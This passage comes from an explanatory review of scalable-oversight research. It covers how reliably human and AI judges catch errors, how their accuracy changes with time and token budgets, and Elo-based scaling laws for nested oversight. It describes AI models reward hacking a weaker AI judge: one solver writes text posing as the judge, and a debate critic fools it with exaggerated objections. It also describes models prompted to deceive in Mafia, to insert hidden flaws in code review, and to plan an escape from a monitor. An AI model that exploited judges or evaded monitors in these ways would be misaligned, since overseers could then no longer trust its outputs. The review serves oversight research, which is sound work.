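| 60% | 400 | 160 | 76% | 40% |
| 80% | 200 | 40 | 84% | 20% |
| 95% | 50 | 0 | 95% | 0% |

The judge's accuracy rises from 76% to 95% while the share of errors caught falls to zero. A second judge who checked the strongest AI carefully, catching 60% of its wrong outputs and mistakenly rejecting 5% of its correct ones, would score about 93%. That is two points below the judge who accepts everything, so overall accuracy ranks the worse overseer higher.

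A time curve can mislead in the same way. A judge who always defers to a 95% accurate model will score 95% at every time limit, and so will appear to be fast and have a high accuracy ceiling. Experimenters should therefore plot the share of wrong outputs that judges catch. They should also report how many correct outputs judges reject, since a judge who rejects everything catches every error.

In consultancy, the adviser is wrong half of the time, so a judge who always trusts it scores only 50%. But judges in real oversight expect a capable model to be right, and this design removes that expectation. Recchia and colleagues kept it by telling people that the model was usually but not always correct.

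In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, the model alone scored 75% and people who chatted with it scored 69%. People who also read arguments for both answers scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model. The extended version of the paper, however, reports that the two-sided arguments improved accuracy on the questions where the model was wrong. Overall accuracy would have hidden most of that benefit.

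Their main experiment gave people much more time. The 106 participants each answered 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban (a constructed language), and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online after seeing the model's answer. Their final accuracy was 73% to 74%, compared with the model's 75%, so they would have scored at least as well by agreeing with the model every time and doing no research.

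This research raised people's confidence even in wrong answers, though not as much as in right ones. Many said they trusted the model because they had found nothing to contradict it. Twenty minutes is enough to find some support for most plausible answers, but may be too little for a layperson to find the exception in evidence law that makes one wrong.

### Confident reviewers of a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often people catch errors and how confident they feel. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. On two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect that broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read, run and edit the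 code or question the agent, and they moved on once they were satisfied.

They fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence averaged only 0.2 to 0.3 points higher when they had fixed the defect, so a developer could not use these ratings to decide which reviews to repeat.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. These averages don't show how success depends on the time allowed, because participants chose how long to spend. Anyone who found a defect also had to repair the code and test it again, which may explain some of the extra time.

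Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded what people did, which is better evidence of whether time was the obstacle. In 65 of the 71 cases, people did some checking beyond what the task required. In 23 of those, the checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. One defect made the code ignore refunds when adding up a customer's charges. The supplied example might not reveal this, but a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

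People produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they didn't realize what it meant. More time would not help someone who keeps running an uninformative test, but it could help someone who used the time to work out what might go wrong, which seems to take skill. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

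People also did better when they had a reason to be suspicious. After the first three tasks, they saw which of their solutions had failed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but the checks they did were more often relevant. Practice could explain part of the improvement.

The suspicion may not last. People fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but in one of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this is a weak result, but it matters for oversight because a highly capable agent would be correct most of the time.

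### Training against an AI judge

Developers also train models on the verdicts of AI judges, which can be wrong in ways that the model learns to exploit. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding an opponent reduces this exploitation. They trained a model similar to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems, using verdicts from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the reward. They used the correct answers only to measure the effects of training.

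When the solver trained alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text written as if by the judge. The judge's weights never changed, but its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Wen and colleagues' human reviewers had kept working for as long as before, whereas this AI judge did less work as the solver became more persuasive, so a generous limit would not have guaranteed a thorough review.

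In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against each solution. The judge voted eight times on whether the solution was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was the rest.

Kenton and colleagues scored the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares its verdicts with the truth and counts both kinds of mistake. A score of 1 means perfect judgment, and 0 means the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In the earlier example, the careful judge would score about 0.45 and the judge who accepts everything would score 0 by convention. The AI judge's score fell steadily when the solver trained alone but stayed stable for much longer in debate.

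The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. This is a small gain, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on accuracy staying near its peak. Without ground truth, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall or know when to stop training.

However, debate gives the critic the same incentive to exploit the judge. In a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that the critic fooled the judge and the solver's accuracy collapsed until they limited the length of the critic's response. In the successful runs, they capped it at 50 to 150 words. Even then, the critic used bold text and capital letters and insisted that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. A tight word limit could also keep an honest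 critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry less about the critic's honesty because they discard the critic after training and deploy only the solver. They accept a critic who argues too aggressively if the solver learns to produce correct answers. That standard is reasonable for training but poor for a person who has to decide whether a particular output is safe to use.

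An experiment can meet one standard and fail the other. Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent project, also on mathematics with a weaker AI judge, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. The solver can still improve under a judge who rejects too many solutions, as long as the judge rejects bad ones more often than good ones. Kenton and colleagues note that the other project's model could already solve most of its problems before training, which may explain the different result.

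Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* reports a less encouraging result for a related protocol, in which AI provers compete to convince an estimator. They matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but the trained agents exploited the estimator's weaknesses or stopped giving it useful information. Together, these results suggest that an opponent can protect a judge from a persuasive solver, but only if the rules also stop the opponent from exploiting the judge.

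Kenton and colleagues also tested an AI judge under something close to a shorter time limit. They turned off its hidden reasoning and restricted its written response to fewer than 50 words. A solver trained without a critic exploited this judge faster than the unrestricted one, and one round of criticism gave less protection. Letting the solver reply to the critic raised the solver's accuracy nearly to the level it had reached with the unrestricted judge and one round of criticism. The restricted judge started from a lower score, but its judgment deteriorated at about the same rate as the unrestricted judge's.

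## AI judges allowed a set number of checks

A time limit caps how long people can work on a judgment, but they may stop early or spend the time badly. An experimenter can measure an AI judge's work directly. One way is to set a query budget, the number of factual checks the judge may make before deciding. Another is to vary how many tokens it writes. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) studies theoretically how few bits of a debate a judge needs to read. In practice, a judge with a few checks can do worse than a judge with none.

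### Debates about invented worlds

Joey Marcellino posted an experiment of this kind on the forum LessWrong in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote page-length descriptions of three imaginary continents, and Marcellino generated 106 questions that required combining several facts from the descriptions. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one state's economy relative to its rival's. Every question had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one.

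Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, read the description and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge was either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B. It saw only the transcript, but before deciding, it could send a limited number of the debaters' claims to an "oracle", another copy of the 70B model. The oracle had the description and replied that the description supported the claim, contradicted it or didn't address it.

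Each judge decided 318 debates, three per question, once each with zero, one, two and five checks allowed. Marcellino also allowed the 70B judge 20 checks on each of 39 debates. The 8B judge couldn't do this because that many checks filled its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once.

| Checks allowed | Dishonest wins, 70B judge | Dishonest wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
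| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

Both judges made more mistakes with one, two or five checks than with none. With two checks, the dishonest debater's win rate was 7.5 percentage points higher for each judge.

### How a check can mislead

Marcellino read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks and incorrectly with them. In about 60% of the 70B judge's cases, the judge had asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the oracle had indicated that it was false. For example, the judge asked whether the text stated that the Directorate had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron "without dispute". The description included the payment but not whether anyone disputed the penalty. The oracle answered no, which made a mostly accurate claim look false.

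The 8B judge usually made a different mistake. In about 80% of its errors, it had checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and took the oracle's confirmation as a reason to believe the debater's conclusion. A more accurate oracle would not fix this, because the oracle's answer was right.

Both mistakes probably do more harm when the judge has few checks. A judge with one check learns about only one of many claims and may give it too much weight. Twenty checks on a page of text would cover most of what the debaters disagree about, so one bad answer would matter less.

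The 70B judge's accuracy was 98.1% with no checks, then 91.2%, 90.6%, 94.7% and finally 100% as the number of checks increased. The simple speed-accuracy function can't describe this dip because it can rise toward a ceiling or, with unusual settings, fall toward a floor, but can't fall and then rise. Describing the dip would take a second term, for a harm that fades as checks accumulate, and five points are too few to estimate all the parameters.

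A dip in accuracy also complicates equivalent time, which assumes that a judge improves with a larger budget. The 70B judge was more than 94% accurate with no checks, less than 94% accurate with one or two, and above 94% again with five. An experimenter who compared only zero and two checks would conclude that checking lowers accuracy, while one who compared only two and 20 would conclude that it helps.

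### How much of the dip is real

The 318 debates cover 106 questions, with three debates on each. Debates about the same question are likely to go the same way, so the effective sample size is between 106 and 318. The 70B judge made six mistakes with no checks and 28 with one check. This difference is probably real, since it is 3.9 standard errors if every debate counts separately and still about 2.2 if all three debates on a question always had the same result.

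The other changes are less certain. The 8B judge's increase from 18.6% to 21.4% is under one standard error even on the generous count. Its total increase, from 18.6% to 26.1%, is 2.3 standard errors on the generous count and 1.3 on the strict one. The 70B judge's recovery between two and five checks is similarly uncertain, at 2.0 standard errors on the generous count and 1.1 on the strict one. Each judge saw the same transcripts at every budget, so comparing its verdicts debate by debate could be more precise than these rough figures.

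Zero mistakes in 39 debates is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%, or more if the debates came from only a few questions. If 20 checks were no better than none, the 70B judge would still have had an almost even chance of making no mistakes. So the experiment gives little evidence that even 20 checks are better than none.

The 70B judge also had very little room to improve. Without checks, it gave 312 right verdicts and only six wrong ones, so an occasionally misleading oracle was likely to do more harm than good. The same checks might help a judge who starts near 50%. Some verdicts would also have changed without checks, because the judges' settings allowed a little randomness. Running the zero-check condition twice would show how many.

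Marcellino attributes the misleading answers more to the oracle's design than to any deep weakness of debate, and notes that the larger judge was less easily swayed by irrelevant facts. But he expects even human-level judges to sometimes make both mistakes.

The 8B judge made far more mistakes than the 70B judge, however many checks it was allowed. Its best result, with no checks, had about ten times as many mistakes as the 70B judge's. The debaters were always the same model, so this doesn't show that the gap between judge and debaters caused the mistakes. Marcellino suggests that the 8B model may be too weak to judge these questions reliably, whichever model is debating.

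### Giving the judge more tokens

Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can control how long that reasoning is. A hard cap stops it at a fixed number of tokens, while an effort setting controls roughly how hard the model thinks but doesn't fix the exact length.

Anjum (2025), in *When Reasoning Beats Scale*, set hard caps on the number of tokens a judge could use. The judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, had to distinguish correct database queries from incorrect ones. With a cap of 256 tokens, it gave no usable verdict more than 94% of the time, and its accuracy was below 2%. This is far worse than guessing, because the cap cut the model off before it answered. A person who runs out of time can still guess, so very small token budgets aren't equivalent to very short time limits.

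Accuracy leveled off at around 1,024 tokens, and doubling the cap after that added less than 0.4%. At 1,024 tokens, the judge scored a correct query above an incorrect one only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Anjum also found that longer reasoning became more repetitive, much as Kliegl's memory experiments would suggest. The judge seems to have been limited by its ability rather than by the token cap.

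*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested six effort settings on a harder task. The judges were three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, from largest to smallest Sol, Terra and Luna. They reviewed records of AI agents operating a computer, often over hundreds of steps. For each step, the judge had to say which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. The human annotators who supplied the ground truth spent five to 20 hours on each task.

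The table shows each judge's average agreement with the human labels, measured as a macro-F1 score, which weights rare and common labels equally and has a maximum of 100. The average number of tokens the judge wrote per task is in parentheses.

| Reasoning effort | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8 (2,069) | 77.2 (1,961) | 71.0 (1,932) |
| Low | 78.4 (2,706) | 75.6 (2,609) | 70.6 (2,309) |
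| Medium | 80.1 (3,631) | 76.2 (2,925) | 71.3 (2,942) |
| High | 81.5 (4,900) | 77.1 (4,168) | 72.9 (6,713) |
| Extra high | 82.0 (7,072) | 79.3 (7,192) | 74.5 (11,736) |
| Maximum | 82.0 (12,004) | 80.9 (18,266) | 75.7 (18,111) |

Sol's scores follow the familiar pattern, rising quickly and then leveling off well below the 95.4 that a second human reviewer achieved. Terra did worse with a little reasoning than with none, and needed the second-highest setting to do clearly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that a small allowance may cut the model's explicit reasoning short, while a model that writes no reasoning relies on its internal processing and loses nothing. If so, Terra's dip has a different cause from the dip in the debates. Luna's dip is only 0.4 points and could easily be noise.

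Extra tokens made up for part of the difference between judges. Luna at maximum effort matched Terra at low effort, using about seven times as many tokens but costing about a sixth as much. However, Luna never matched Terra with no reasoning. Terra at maximum effort slightly outperformed Sol at medium effort but never reached Sol's score at high effort. Whether a weaker judge has an equivalent time therefore depends on which of the stronger judge's effort settings it has to match.

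More reasoning also made Sol worse at judging whether subgoals were feasible. With no reasoning, 9.7% of its feasibility labels were "infeasible", and this fell to 5.1% at maximum effort, compared with 15.3% for human annotators. The average score rose even as Sol became too optimistic about what the agent could achieve.

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small models as judges of other models' answers to questions on math, science and general reasoning. It compared two budgets: a 10-token verdict and up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. Of the 13 judges tested at both, eight marked math more accurately with the smaller budget, and eight marked general reasoning more accurately with the larger one. One judge improved from 71% to 95% with the larger budget on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense language understanding.

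These judges also received the correct answer, so marking math often meant comparing two numbers, and extra reasoning could add little. The prompt changed along with the token budget, since judges giving short verdicts were told to look only at the final answer. Still, the difference between judges could be large. The weakest, with one billion parameters, reached 66% with the long budget, while Phi-4, with 14 billion, reached 90% with ten tokens.

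In some experiments, how much a judge reasons hardly affects its accuracy. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that judges classifying answers as accurate or not were right 96.5% of the time at default effort and 96.4% at low effort. Those scores leave little room for improvement, but effort also made no real difference on a much harder part of the test, where judges scored 64.2% and 64.5%.

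Missing evidence can also limit a judge. *PlaylistEval* (Islam and Song, 2026) asked AI judges to choose between two answers about roughly 100 hours of video. The judges saw only 128 frames, with the accompanying audio or a transcript. Even the best tool for selecting frames found the right part of the video only 37.9% of the time. More thinking barely helped, because the judges often lacked the footage they needed. The debate judges who couldn't see the story also lacked evidence they needed.

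### The overseen model has a budget too

Experiments on judges usually keep the overseen model's effort fixed, but developers can increase it too by giving the model more test-time compute, which is computation spent while it works on a task rather than during training. To measure how much this changes what models can do, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far larger token budgets than evaluators normally allow (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*).

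The gains differed greatly between benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, increasing the budget from one million to ten million tokens raised the average success rate by 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many fields, going from 64,000 to five million tokens added 11.9 points. The gains on both benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath average comes from only 12 problems. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, raising the budget from 16,000 to ten million tokens added 0.3 points.

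These scores count a model as successful if any of its submissions is correct, which overstates the performance of a model that can't tell which of its attempts is right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. An overseer may therefore have to judge which of several plausible answers is correct.

Newer models usually gained more from large budgets, mainly because they could solve harder tasks and did so more reliably. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures this with an 80% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes 80% of the time. On cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon from about two hours to about 14. Among models released over the previous year, the horizon grew about 60%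 faster at the larger budget. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks.

The oversight gap therefore depends on both budgets. Suppose a developer measures how well reviewers catch errors in two-hour tasks, then gives the same agent 20 times as many tokens and lets it take on 14-hour tasks. The agent's weights haven't changed, but reviewers with the same time limit now have about seven times as much work to understand. The old time curve may no longer apply, just as it may not after the developer trains the model to be more persuasive.

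AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code. This is mildly reassuring, because a judge can often run the same checks. But those checks test whether the code performs its task, and code with a hidden vulnerability could pass all of them.

McFadyen and colleagues measured success at tasks, not how hard the outputs were to judge, so their results don't show how much oversight suffers. An experiment could measure this by testing every combination of several token budgets for the overseen model and several budgets for the judge. In a debate, both the honest and dishonest sides would get the extra tokens, and the judge's accuracy could rise or fall.

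## Oversight success plotted against differences in Elo rating

The experiments so far changed the oversight gap by giving the judge or the overseen model more time or computation. Researchers can also change the gap by using different models. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) paired 14 language models as overseers and adversaries in four games. They recorded how often each overseer won, then used the results to predict how well oversight would work against much stronger models.

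They wanted to know how often oversight fails. Earlier researchers had mostly asked whether an AI oversight scheme could succeed in principle. Other dangerous technologies already have numerical limits on failure. US regulators, for example, want a reactor core to suffer damage less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

### From wins to ratings

In each game, an overseer (which Engels and colleagues call the Guard) tries to catch or contain an adversary (the Houdini). Every model plays both roles against every model, including itself, so 14 models produce 196 win rates. The overseer is the weaker model in only 91 of these pairings.

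Each model gets two domain Elos per game, one as overseer and one as adversary, because a model that is good at spotting lies may not be good at telling them. If the overseer's rating is $E_O$ and the adversary's is $E_A$, the Elo formula gives the overseer's chance of winning as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_A - E_O)/400}}$$

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins 50% of the time. An overseer rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9.1% of the time. Each further 400 points divides the odds of winning by ten.

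Engels and colleagues searched for the ratings whose predicted win rates came closest to the observed ones. The predictions depend only on differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating in a game wouldn't change them. A Mafia rating of 1,200 therefore can't be compared with a debate rating of 1,200.

General Elo is each model's rating on the Chatbot Arena website. Plotting domain Elo against general Elo gives two lines per game, one for overseers and one for adversaries.

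A capability curve follows from those two lines. Suppose both are straight, with slopes $m_O$ for overseers and $m_A$ for adversaries, and let $L_0$ be the difference between their intercepts. If the overseer has general Elo $g$ and the adversary is $\Delta$ points higher, the overseer's lead in the game is

$$L_0 + (m_O - m_A)\,g - m_A \Delta$$

For a given overseer, the adversaries' slope alone determines how quickly success falls as the gap widens. If that slope is 1, each 100-point increase in an adversary's general Elo lowers the overseer's relative rating in the game by 100 points. If the slope is 0, the success curve is flat.

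The middle term disappears only when the two slopes are equal. Otherwise, the same gap gives different results for weak pairs and strong pairs. Suppose the overseers' slope is 0.5, the adversaries' slope is 1, and some pair is evenly matched. If both models improve by 200 general points, the gap stays the same, but the overseer falls 100 points behind in the game and wins 36% of the time. So a capability curve needs to specify the overseer's strength as well as the gap.

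### A line with two flat ends

Domain Elo can't rise in a straight line forever. Below some level of general ability, a player can't follow the rules, as with a toddler at a chessboard. Above some higher level, nobody can play any better, as with two perfect players of tic-tac-toe. Engels and colleagues therefore expected a sloped line between two plateaus:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_{\text{low}} & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_{\text{low}} + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_{\text{high}} & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

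Here $g_1$ is the general Elo at which a model starts to play competently, $g_2$ is the general Elo at which further ability stops helping, and the slope $\alpha$ is the domain Elo points gained per general Elo point. Engels and colleagues call this shape a double ReLU, after a function common in neural networks. They made the middle section straight for simplicity and accept that the real relationship may be curved.

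A given set of models may not reach either plateau, so they fitted four versions to each set of ratings: a straight line, a line with only the lower plateau, a line with only the upper one, and the full shape. A version with more parameters will almost always fit at least as well, so they chose between them with the Akaike information criterion,

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln \hat{L}$$

where $k$ is the number of parameters and $\hat{L}$ is the likelihood of the data under the best fit. The version with the lowest AIC wins. A straight line has two parameters, and each plateau adds one. To earn its place, a plateau has to make the observed ratings more than about 2.7 times as likely. That is a fairly lenient test with only 14 models, and the usual correction for small samples would penalize plateaus more heavily. If the criterion chooses a straight line, there may still be a plateau just beyond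 the strongest model tested.

Engels and colleagues checked the shape of the curve on a simple counting game. Two players take turns saying one to four consecutive numbers, starting from 1, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Each model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs played each other.

The ratings showed all three parts of the curve. The weakest models often failed to produce legal moves, the middle ones improved roughly in line with general Elo, and the strongest had found the winning strategy and could improve no further. The first player's upper plateau was higher than the second's, as expected in a game the first player can always win. This shows that the double ReLU can describe a game where competence has an obvious beginning and end, but not where the plateaus lie in a game about oversight or whether models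 will reach them.

### Mafia and debate

Mafia is a party game about finding a liar. In this version, one model plays all five villagers, the overseers, and another plays the single Mafia member, the adversary. Each night the Mafia member removes one villager. Each day every remaining player speaks three times and then votes on whom to remove. The villagers win if they vote out the Mafia member, and the Mafia member wins once only one villager is left.

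Ratings for both roles rose roughly linearly with general Elo, with a steeper slope for the overseers. In this game, detection improves faster than deception as models become more capable. Engels and colleagues note that a different setup could change the slopes, such as one with several Mafia members who could collude or with villagers of mixed ability. The villagers also know that exactly one player is lying, whereas most overseers have to work out whether anything is wrong.

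In debate, the judge is the overseer and the debaters are the adversaries. Each debate lasts three rounds. The questions came from four datasets, 20 from each. The main results use TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. More capable judges did better, but more capable debaters did not win more often, so the adversaries' line was nearly flat. Results were similar on QuALITY and on a set of logic puzzles, though noisier on the puzzles. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, neither line rose much.

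Each dataset has only 20 questions, so a ten-point difference between two judges' accuracy corresponds to two questions. A judge's rating combines results against many debaters, which reduces some of the noise, but every debate in a dataset draws on the same 20 questions. If a few of those questions happened to suit the stronger judges, the overseers' slope would be too steep.

TruthfulQA also has no accompanying story for the experimenter to hide. A stronger judge may simply know more of the answers, so part of the overseers' slope may come from knowledge rather than skill at weighing arguments.

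Engels and colleagues suggest that a specialized overseer might stay effective even against extremely persuasive agents. Their debates are weak evidence for this because the same model argued both sides. A stronger model makes the dishonest debater more persuasive but also makes the honest one better at exposing mistakes, and the two effects could cancel out. Engels and colleagues followed the debate setup of *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024), which found that stronger debaters modestly increased judges' accuracy. In Elo terms, that result would make the adversaries' line slope slightly downward. A flat line doesn't show much about how well an overseer resists a persuasive model that nobody argues against, such as the consultants and trained models described earlier.

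### Code review and a simulated escape

In the code-review game, the adversary tries to add a hidden flaw to a working program, and the overseer judges whether the program contains one. An adversary that can't produce a working flaw loses regardless of the overseer's verdict. Overseers' ratings in this game barely rose with general Elo, while adversaries' rose steeply. Adversaries' ratings started lower and stayed below overseers' across the models tested, but they would eventually overtake them if both trends continued.

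The steep line mostly reflects the adversaries' ability to write a working flaw. Engels and colleagues report in an appendix that, when they tested adversaries against one fixed overseer, the more capable ones produced more working flaws, but those flaws were no more likely to get past the overseer than the working flaws of weaker adversaries.

The same rule could help explain why the overseers' line is so flat. Adversaries of every ability often failed to produce a working flaw, and each failure counted as a win for the overseer. Those games can't distinguish good overseers from bad ones. A curve that used only programs with working flaws would measure oversight better.

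The fourth game simulates an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to contain it. Each side submits plans, and a third model, always Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates what happens and decides who won. The ratings therefore measure which plans the narrator model rates as more convincing. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that planning an escape or containment is very different from carrying it out.

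In a forum post also titled *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues write that adversaries' ratings rose with general Elo, but more slowly than overseers' ratings and with a messier fit. They changed the rules to try to make stronger adversaries do better, for instance by limiting the number of actions and telling the narrator to be strict, but the results hardly changed.

From the four games, they conclude that a good oversight protocol should give overseers an advantage at the start and reward extra ability more in the overseer than in the adversary. An overseer with the steeper line can still lose most games if that line starts far enough below the adversary's.

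### Overseers in a chain

A series of overseers might be able to supervise an adversary that is much too strong for a single overseer. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If the oversight succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next, still stronger model. Many proposals for supervising superhuman AI depend on some version of this idea.

Suppose the final adversary is $\Delta$ points above the first overseer in general Elo and $D$ points above it in domain Elo. The chain covers the distance in $n$ equal steps, and both lines have a slope of 1. At equal general ability, an overseer would lead by $\Delta - D$ points in the game. At each step it faces an adversary that is $\Delta/n$ points more capable, so its lead shrinks to $\Delta - D - \Delta/n$. Every overseer has to win for the chain to succeed. If the steps are independent, the chance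 of success is the product of the chances at each step:

$$P(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(D - \Delta + \Delta/n)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

In a game with a general gap of 400 and a domain gap of 0, overseers would beat an equally capable adversary 91% of the time. The final adversary's extra 400 points of general Elo exactly cancel that advantage.

| Steps | Adversary's extra general Elo at each step | Overseer's domain lead at each step | Chance of winning each step | Chance of winning them all |
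|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 133 | 267 | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 100 | 300 | 84.9% | 52.0% |

Two steps are best. More steps make each game easier, but no overseer's chance of success in a game can exceed 91%, and oversight could fail at each additional game.

Nesting helps here only because the overseer starts with an advantage. If the domain gap is also 400, an overseer and an equally capable adversary are evenly matched, and one step succeeds 9.1% of the time, compared with 5.8% for two steps. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best when the two gaps are equal, and also when the game becomes extremely hard for overseers.

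At the other extreme, when the game heavily favors overseers, the best number of steps approaches $\Delta \ln(10)/400$, or about one step for every 174 points of the gap in general Elo. For a gap of 1,500 points, the formula gives 8.6 steps and a direct search gives nine. In some favorable games, choosing the best number of steps raises the chance of success from about 5% to about 95%.

Counterintuitively, if the domain gap stays fixed, a larger general gap makes oversight easier. This is because the adversary needs more general ability to reach the same skill at the game, so the adversaries close to the first overseer's level must be weaker players. This doesn't mean that making an adversary more capable makes it easier to oversee. In an actual game with a rising adversary line, extra general ability would also increase the domain gap.

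A plateau can remove the benefit of nesting. If the first overseer already plays as well as any overseer can, replacing it with a more capable one won't help, so a single step is best.

### Predictions for a 400-point gap

Engels and colleagues applied this to the four games by extending the fitted lines, assuming that neither side plateaus, and looking for the number of steps with the highest predicted success. The table combines their descriptions of the slopes with the estimates in the conference abstract of *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, so even a 400-point gap is an extrapolation.

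| Game | Overseers' line | Adversaries' line | Predicted success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Nearly flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster than adversaries' | Rises | 13.5% |
| Code review | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Escape scenario | Rises faster than adversaries' | Rises more slowly, with a poor fit | 9.4% |

In debate, Mafia and the escape scenario, the best number of steps grows with the gap, because overseers later in the chain are stronger relative to their adversaries. In code review, two steps are best for a middle range of gaps. At larger gaps, adversaries have overtaken overseers, and one step is best.

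A judge who picks a side at random is right half of the time, which makes debate appear far safer than the other games. Rescaled for guessing, as in the earlier QuALITY table, debate's 51.7% becomes about 3 out of 100. The prediction barely changes with the gap because the debaters' line is nearly flat, so the first judge has almost the same chance against a weak debater as against a strong one. Every step has to succeed, so a chain can't succeed more often than its first step, and adding better judges can't help much if the first one is close to guessing.

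Engels and colleagues write that random players almost never win the other three games, but this doesn't seem true of Mafia. Suppose the Mafia member removes one villager on the first night, and each vote then removes a player at random. The first vote has a 1 in 5 chance of removing the Mafia member. If it fails, three players remain after the next night, and the second vote has a 1 in 3 chance. The villagers therefore win about 47% of the time. If the first vote comes before the first night, they win about 38% of the time.

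The 13.5% success rate predicted for Mafia is much worse than the villagers could achieve by ignoring the discussion and voting at random. A clever Mafia member could push the rate that low by persuading the villagers to remove one another. But an overseer that knew it was badly outmatched could stop listening, and its chance of success would then stop falling, however capable the adversary became.

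The code-review estimate has a similar problem. If stronger adversaries write more working flaws but don't hide them any better, the overseer's success should fall until every flaw works, then level off at the share of working flaws the overseer can catch. The fitted line keeps falling past that point. The 10.0% estimate could still be right, or even too high, if future models learn to write subtler flaws, but the measured slope isn't evidence that they will.

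The formula for time curves included a term for chance, so predicted accuracy could never fall below that of guessing. The Elo formula has no such term, and its predictions approach zero as the gap grows. The forum version of *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* states that success quickly falls to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points. The paper makes an exception for debate, where predicted success settles near 50%. Adding a minimum success rate to each game, measured with overseers who guess, would make the other predictions more believable.

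### Assumptions behind the estimates

Engels and colleagues list several limitations. They prompted the adversaries to deceive, and a model trained to deceive might be much better at it. They couldn't train all the models this way because many were proprietary. The games are also much simpler than real oversight, and the researchers suggest trying the framework on RLHF and other realistic settings next.

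Prompts also affected the overseers. In Mafia, the instructions warned villagers that their opponents were skilled at deception. Overseers who expect honest work may do worse than these villagers, since Dissanayake and colleagues' programmers became better at fixing silent defects after they had seen some of their solutions fail.

The product formula assumes that the steps are independent, but Engels and colleagues note that real dependencies could make errors compound or cancel out. In the two-step example, each overseer wins 76% of the time and the chain succeeds 57.7% of the time. Because one failure is enough to break the chain, it would succeed more often if the overseers tended to fail together. It would succeed 76% of the time if they always failed on the same occasions, and only 52% of the time if their failures never coincided.

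The opposite is true when several overseers check the same output, since a second overseer helps only if it can catch what the first one missed. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) warns that supervising models can share the biases of the models they monitor and fail together. This also matters within each step, because the five villagers are copies of one model, and the overseer's verdict in code review is a majority of five votes by the same model. If all five had the same blind spot, they would give a confident wrong answer.

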